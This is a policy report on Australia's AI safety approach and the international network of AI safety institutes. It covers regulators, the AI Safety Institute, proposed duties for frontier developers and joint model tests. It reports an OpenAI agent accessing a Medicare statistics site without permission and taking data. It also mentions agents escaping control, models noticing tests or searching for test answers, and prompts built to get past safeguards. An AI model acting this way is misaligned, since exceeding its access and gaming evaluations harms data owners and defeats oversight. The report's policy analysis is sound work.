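The Australian Government explains its reasons in *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on safety. Most Australian laws are "technology-neutral", meaning that they apply to a harm regardless of which technology caused it. Regulators already know their industries, and the government can change the law for a particular harm, such as sexual deepfakes, once it understands the problem. Businesses were also unsure who would be liable when they used AI, and the government thought it could help by explaining how existing laws apply. Regulators were to report any gaps they found to a new AI Safety Institute, and the government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

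There is a reasonable case for looking for gaps in existing laws first. A general act might require a bank to do a second risk assessment much like the one its financial regulator already expects. It would also need to define high-risk AI, and New York's experience with hiring tools shows that a definition can go badly wrong. The government took a similar approach to copyright. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government chose to monitor AI's effects on intellectual property for three years, drawing on recommendations from the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body.

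Critics thought the existing laws were inadequate. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports warnings from legal and academic experts that the decision left organisations exposed to new risks, especially from high-stakes automated decisions. Supporters praised the plan's attention to innovation and economic opportunity. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, complained that the plan for safety was little more than "a single dot point". The government had also scrapped its proposal for a permanent advisory body of AI experts.

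The two sides were partly answering different questions. One was looking for gaps in the law, which meant checking whether each harm was already illegal. The guardrails would have made organisations test for harms before they happened. Discrimination by a hiring tool can be illegal under a technology-neutral law and still go unnoticed, because the law doesn't require anyone to look for it. Even laws that prohibited every harm would therefore not have replaced the guardrails.

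In its reply to a Senate inquiry into AI adoption, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026), the Australian Government again said it would build on existing laws.

### Looking for gaps in consumer and medical device law

The Treasury reviewed whether the Australian Consumer Law, which covers faulty goods, unsafe products and misleading sales, protects people who buy AI products and services as well as it protects other customers. According to the plan, the Treasury found that the law does, including on safety, and identified only "minor opportunities" to make existing rules clearer. The government promised to consult the states and territories and make the changes "when appropriate", but gave no date. It still listed consumer protection among its AI safety priorities in July 2026, as Carolino (2026) reports in *Australia lists consumer protection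 and a digital duty of care*.

The same protection may be less useful to someone who buys an AI product. A customer can see that a kettle doesn't boil, but may never learn that a chatbot gave them bad tax advice. A review of consumer law also focuses on customers, so it does little for a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, led a review titled *Clarifying and Strengthening the Regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. The TGA already oversees AI in these products, and the title indicates that the review examined whether its rules were clear and strong enough. The plan cites the review as evidence that the government is acting but does not mention any gap in the rules, proposed amendment or deadline. A separate review of AI across healthcare was still under way when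 the plan appeared.

Privacy law is a better example of Parliament closing a gap. From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must say in its privacy policy if it uses substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people. Mills explains that the policy must list the kinds of personal information used and the types of decision made. Serious and repeated breaches of privacy law can bring penalties of up to A$50 million.

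An employer whose software automatically rejects applicants will probably have to disclose this in its privacy policy. That would help with a problem seen in New York, where applicants often don't know that a tool has assessed them. But few people read a privacy policy before they apply for a job, and the new rule does not require the employer to test the tool. Parliament passed this modest change in 2024 and gave organisations two years to prepare. Reforms to tackle algorithmic bias, which would matter more to applicants, were only "being considered" when the plan came out.

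### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The taxpayer-funded institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. MLex reports initial funding of A$29.9 million and a planned start in early 2026.

The institute studies "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build them, and helps regulators deal with "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses an AI system. If a discrimination regulator suspected the hiring tool of bias, for example, the institute could advise it on how to test the tool. The regulator would still decide whether to act. The government assigned these tasks in a policy document, and the plan does not mention a statute that would require the institute to give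 advice or companies to cooperate with it.

The institute's A$29.9 million budget is small for this work. If spread over three years, it would pay for about 33 specialists at an assumed A$300,000 a year each, with nothing left for computing. Britain's institute has about three times as many specialists and doesn't have to support every regulator in the country.

In early March 2026 the institute was still recruiting, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser noted. By November, ministers were planning to give it a much larger role in testing frontier models because of an event in June.

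### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without permission. So (2026) reports in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the consequences "minor" but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

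The breach also exposed a weakness in the search for gaps in existing laws. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it was still unclear in November whether the agent's actions had broken any Australian law. It is harder to say who committed a crime when an agent breaks into a site and nobody at the company intended it than when a person does so on purpose. Reviews of consumer law and medical device software would not have found this problem, because it falls under neither.

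Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review, including one to consider changes to the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm, but they would have to show what steps were reasonable, which testers and developers do not yet agree on. The government has withheld the full review on national security grounds.

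Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee was holding its own inquiry. In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

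### New duties for frontier developers

Albanese had already begun to move away from the light approach of the National AI Plan. In July 2026 he set up an Office of AI in his own department to develop mandatory Australian standards for AI, but it was to start with data centres and copyright. On 10 November, after the Medicare review, he added safety. Developers of the most advanced models would have six duties:

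1. Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks.
3. Allow independent assessments of their models.
4. Tell the government quickly about significant incidents, including "misaligned" behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.
5. Publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Update their practices as standards change.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties". The government has only proposed this regulator, although So describes it as already established. Mills reports that legislation is expected in early 2027, while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) says the government had not set a date for introducing it. Ministers have not published a bill or said how large the penalties would be.

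The duty to report incidents would have made the clearest difference in June, because the government would not have had to wait three months for an email. The duty on security controls is potentially more useful, since it could prevent a breach and would apply before a model's release. But it would be harder to enforce, because developers do most of this work overseas and an Australian regulator would be unlikely to know that a control was missing until an agent escaped.

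Australia's influence over these companies depends partly on what it can offer them. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia becomes part of the supply chain for frontier AI, which means persuading companies to train models there. The committee's idea of permitting training in exchange for early access follows the same logic. But a company that dislikes the conditions can train elsewhere and still sell to Australians. The government's proposed rule is harder to avoid because it would apply to everyone who operates in the Australian market.

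The committee's final report in November discussed the proposed regulator and made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law. The report also called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

### Who would do the work

Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models. This would prevent developers from choosing and paying lenient auditors. However, the new duties may create little business for private assurance firms unless the institute hires some of them. The regulator would be a separate body, but developers may still be guarded with an institute whose findings could lead to a penalty.

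The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, doubts that the country has planned for enough skilled people. It wants the government to set requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The society's members would benefit from more jobs and recognised qualifications, but the question is a fair one to ask about an institute that was still hiring its first staff in March.

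The existing regulators' position is no clearer. The plan's safety chapter makes them responsible for identifying, assessing and dealing with AI harms in their own sectors, but announces no funding for the work. Britain, by contrast, gave its regulators a small sum. Australian regulators are supposed to get expert help from the institute, which will have less time for them if it also has to test every major frontier model.

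The November announcement leaves most of regulators' workload unchanged. As Mills points out, companies that use AI rather than develop frontier models are not the main target of the new duties, and still answer to existing consumer, privacy and workplace safety law. A regulator that suspects a hiring tool of bias will have to find the evidence itself or ask the institute for help.

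## The international network of AI safety institutes

Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to an international network of ten government-backed members that are trying to agree on how to test advanced AI. The network is based on declarations rather than a treaty and has no power over developers. Its members have run three joint testing exercises and, in July 2026, published a guide for outside testers.

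### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network began with the Seoul Statement of Intent, which ten countries and the European Union agreed to at an AI summit in May 2024. They promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to share information about what models can do and where they fail. The United States chaired the first meeting, in San Francisco, that November.

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not join individually, while Kenya joined without signing it. China, which produces many of the best open-weight models, is not a member. The EU's representative, the AI Office, is unusual among the members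 because it can order a developer to provide access to a model.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports the official reason for the change, a "re-focus" on developing methods of testing and evaluation. DSIT's announcement (2025) presented this work as a way to build trust in AI and spread its benefits.

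Politics probably played a part too. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, and the Trump administration disliked the word. A network devoted to measurement was easier for the United States to stay in. CAISI, the American member, hosted the December meeting in San Diego and wrote that the "preliminary consensus" reached there reflected many of its efforts.

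### Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Canada and India

Japan, South Korea and Canada belong to the network, and India has built an institute outside it. None of the four institutes can compel a developer to do anything.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (February 2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry | Government decision | A few dozen staff |
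| South Korea (November 2024) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which the state funds | The AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned at launch |
| Canada (November 2024) | The federal industry department | Government decision | C$50 million over five years |
| India (January 2025) | The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Government decision | A share of about ₹20 crore ($2.4 million) for "safe and trusted AI" |

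Japan's institute coordinates work across many ministries and agencies. In 2024 it published voluntary guides for companies on evaluating and red teaming AI systems. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it sets no fines and does not give the institute power to inspect companies.

Much of the funding for Canada's institute goes to researchers through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council, a federal agency. This lets the institute draw on Canada's strong universities without hiring everyone itself, but academics who choose their own projects may not be available when a regulator needs a model tested quickly. A bill to regulate high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, so there was no new AI regulator for the institute to advise.

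India also relies on universities, in a "hub and spoke" arrangement in which a small central team coordinates projects at other institutions. The whole "safe and trusted AI" strand gets about 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's ₹10,372 crore budget, most of which pays for things like computing power and support for start-ups. That can fund research on, say, bias in Indian languages, but not a team that could test every major frontier model.

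### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis, which the British, American and Canadian institutes lack. The institute's tasks include research on risks, evaluation methods and criteria, standards, and international cooperation. But the Act says only that the science minister "may" operate an institute, so a minister who lost interest could let it shrink without parliament's approval.

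The science ministry holds the legal powers. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the ministry if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and meets other conditions. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

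The Act also requires the ministry to support private bodies that offer outside checks, which it calls "verification and certification", for example with guidelines, equipment, training and help for smaller companies. These checks are voluntary. A company that provides "high-impact" AI, which includes tools for hiring and for judging loan applications, must make an effort to obtain certification beforehand but faces no penalty for not obtaining it.

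Public bodies are supposed to give priority to certified products when they use high-impact AI. For a vendor of hiring tools, this could matter more than the duty to make an effort, since revenue from a public contract can pay for an audit. The preference would do little for a vendor with only private customers. The Act also lets vendors choose their own certifier. South Korean law therefore provides for assurance but creates little compulsory demand for it.

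### The three joint tests

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | General knowledge, made-up answers about a supplied text, and use of several languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages |
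| Agents, July 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Open-weight and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept". The pilot's main lesson was that small differences in method, or in how much effort testers put into getting the best from a model, could change the results. Three skilled government teams tested the same model and had to work out whether a gap between their scores came from the model or from how they had tested it.

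Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language exercise, which examined whether results changed with the language and how AI graders compared with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The languages included English, French and Mandarin, as well as Kiswahili and Telugu, for which developers have much less training data. The prompts asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, breaching privacy and copying protected work, and some used tricks to get past the models' safeguards.

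*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the 2026 report on the exercise, reports that the safeguards, the quality of the models' refusals and the reliability of the graders all varied across languages. A model might refuse a request in one language and answer it in another, and an AI grader that was dependable in English might misjudge a reply in a language it handled less well. Translation also caused problems. For example, if a prompt about tax fraud names an American tax form, a literal translation into Kiswahili doesn't test what a Kenyan criminal would ask. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local circumstances and that human graders need clearer instructions.

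The network's third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, had one strand on leaks and fraud and another on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants cared more about how to test agents than about ranking them, so the report on leaks and fraud identifies the models only as A and B.

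Agents behaved safely much less often than chatbots had in the earlier exercise, where the highest pass rate was about 99%. The AI Security Institute reports a pass rate for agents of about 40% in English, slightly higher than in the other languages overall, though the English rate was lower on some tasks. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for model A and 35% for model B.

The drop is large, but part of it may come from differences between the exercises in models, topics and tasks. The datasets were also small. There is still good reason to expect agents to do worse, because a chatbot can pass by refusing a plainly harmful request, whereas an agent has to detect a harmful step within a long task, such as one that would send a customer's records to the wrong person.

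### Accepting another country's test

Suppose the Japanese institute tests a chatbot with 1,000 harmful prompts, and the chatbot gives 50 unsafe replies. The institute's AI grader flags 40 of them and 10 safe replies, so the institute reports a failure rate of 5%. The British institute runs the same test and gets the same replies, but its stricter grader flags 48 of the unsafe replies and 38 safe ones, so it reports 8.6%. If both countries allow at most 6%, the chatbot passes in Japan and fails in Britain. These numbers are invented, but the language exercise found this kind of unreliability in graders.

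Settings can have the same effect. Testers choose how much "reasoning" a model does before it answers, how random its replies are, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. The company that hosts an open-weight model also matters, because some hosts compress models to save money, which can make them less capable.

A country that wants to rely on a foreign test needs to know exactly what the testers did, but it does not have to share their opinion of the result. Britain could accept Japan's measurement of the failure rate and set a lower maximum than Japan does. Countries with different laws will find it much easier to agree on how to measure something than on how much risk to allow.

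If each of the ten members spent $500,000 testing the same model, they would spend $5 million in total, mostly on repeating each other's work. If they agreed on a method, one member could run the full test and another could repeat a random fifth of it, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Developers would also receive fewer requests for access.

The Common Criteria scheme for IT security suggests how far mutual recognition can go. Governments in the scheme recognise one another's certificates, but mostly only at the lower levels of scrutiny. Where national security is at stake, they prefer to check for themselves. AI safety institutes will probably do the same when testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because they may be unwilling to share the test questions even with allies.

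### The first shared guide

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul again in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, as they finished their first guide to good practice. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party testers who run existing tests and grade the answers with software. It builds on draft guidance from NIST.

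Under the guide, testers first write down why they are testing and what they want to measure. A company with a hiring tool, for example, might care most about not missing strong candidates or not wasting interviews on weak ones, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

The guide says testers should always grade every model in the same way so that results are comparable. But they may give different models different prompts to find out the most each can do, since a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its abilities.

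This freedom tempts testers to keep adjusting the prompts until the score looks right. To prevent that, the guide recommends splitting the test questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30%, kept unseen, for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb. Holding back questions this way makes the final score less precise, because it rests on fewer questions. With 1,000 questions, the final score might rest on 250. If a model got 60% of those right, the margin of error would be about plus or minus six percentage points, twice as large as with all 1,000. A small firm with a small test may have to accept either an imprecise score or one biased by tuning on the same questions.

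The guide also has advice that would help anyone who later checks the work:

- Keep full records of prompts, answers and grades, with the exact version of the model and every setting.
- Compare a sample of the AI grades with human judgements.
- Look for cheating, such as a model that searches for the answers online.
- Report any sign that the model suspected a test, because it may then behave differently from usual. A model that says nothing about being tested may still have noticed.

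The guide is detailed but covers little of what the network's own exercises were about. It leaves out attempts to defeat safeguards, refers testers of AI agents to other documents for the harder problems, and doesn't explain how to interpret results. A tester who follows every step will have a sound score but no advice on whether the system is safe enough to use, which is usually what the client wants to know.

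Individual members have begun to fill the gaps. Alongside the guide, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone, and Canada's wrote about what testers should publish and what they should withhold because it could help an attacker. France's institute advised testers with little money to start by identifying the decision their results will inform, and to run cheap tests before expensive ones. The network plans to focus on AI agents next.

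### Britain's proposals before the G20

By autumn 2026 members were also working on how developers should build models, which the July guide did not cover. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute set out the controls it considered most urgent and invited developers to help work out the details. It hopes the results will later inform formal technical standards but is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

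The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published something similar a few days later. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and telling both the people affected and the government. It defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or security. Countries need a common definition like this to pool incident reports. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and another government might not have known to look for the same thing.

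Britain is also pursuing agreements with individual countries. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards that would help each recognise the other's practices, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They can pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Two close allies can share more than a network of ten can, but Kenya and Singapore, which belong to the network but not the alliance, would not see those reports.

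Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has promised to make AI a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government will announce its priorities early in the year, before a leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when countries agreed on principles and then applied them at home. The main obstacle is the United States, whose White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Voluntary technical standards might avoid that objection, since American agencies are writing some themselves, but a convention with legal duties would not.

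### Who uses the network's work

Two and a half years after the Seoul statement, the network has produced three joint exercises, a set of agreed points and open questions, and one guide. There is little public sign that regulators or assurance firms rely on any of it. The guide was only about five months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to judge the network harshly for this.

The AI Office is the regulator most likely to use the guide. The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign its safety chapter to show that their tests measure what they are meant to and that others can reproduce them, and the guide covers many of the same topics. Singapore could also use the guide when deciding which testing firms to accredit, since it already draws on IMDA's starter kit.

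The members' software has spread further than the network's documents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing framework. Testers who use the same software handle errors and keep records in the same way, which may make their results easier to compare than a guide they have to remember to follow would. But Britain built Inspect itself, so the network deserves little of the credit.

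Critics are right that the network has no authority. It can't make members adopt its guide, let alone developers follow it. Giving it authority would probably have kept some members out, and the United States would be the first to leave. The more useful criticism is that most members can't act on findings at home either.

Dependence on developers' goodwill is a problem mainly for tests before release. The pilot and the language exercise used open-weight models, so the institutes could work together without negotiations, but they learned nothing about the models that governments worry about most.

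Another member's government can also disrupt access that depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain regained access after 17 days. If the two countries had agreed to share full test results, British officials could have worked from the American findings in the meantime. The network had spent nearly two years on methods that would make this possible, but those methods help a government only if it receives the results.

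The remaining criticism is that the institutes change with their governments. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises Britain for turning away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities, and both countries' institutes for now focusing only on security. "Only" is too strong, because the British institute now works on agents that escape their developers' control, which was a central worry of AI safety long before the institute changed its name. But by October 2026 the American institute had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

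The United States helped to lead the pilot under Joe Biden but did not appear among the participants in either of the later exercises, although it has since hosted a meeting and contributed its draft guidance. Most of the leading developers are American, so a test that American officials have not helped to design will carry less weight with the companies whose models it is meant to assess.
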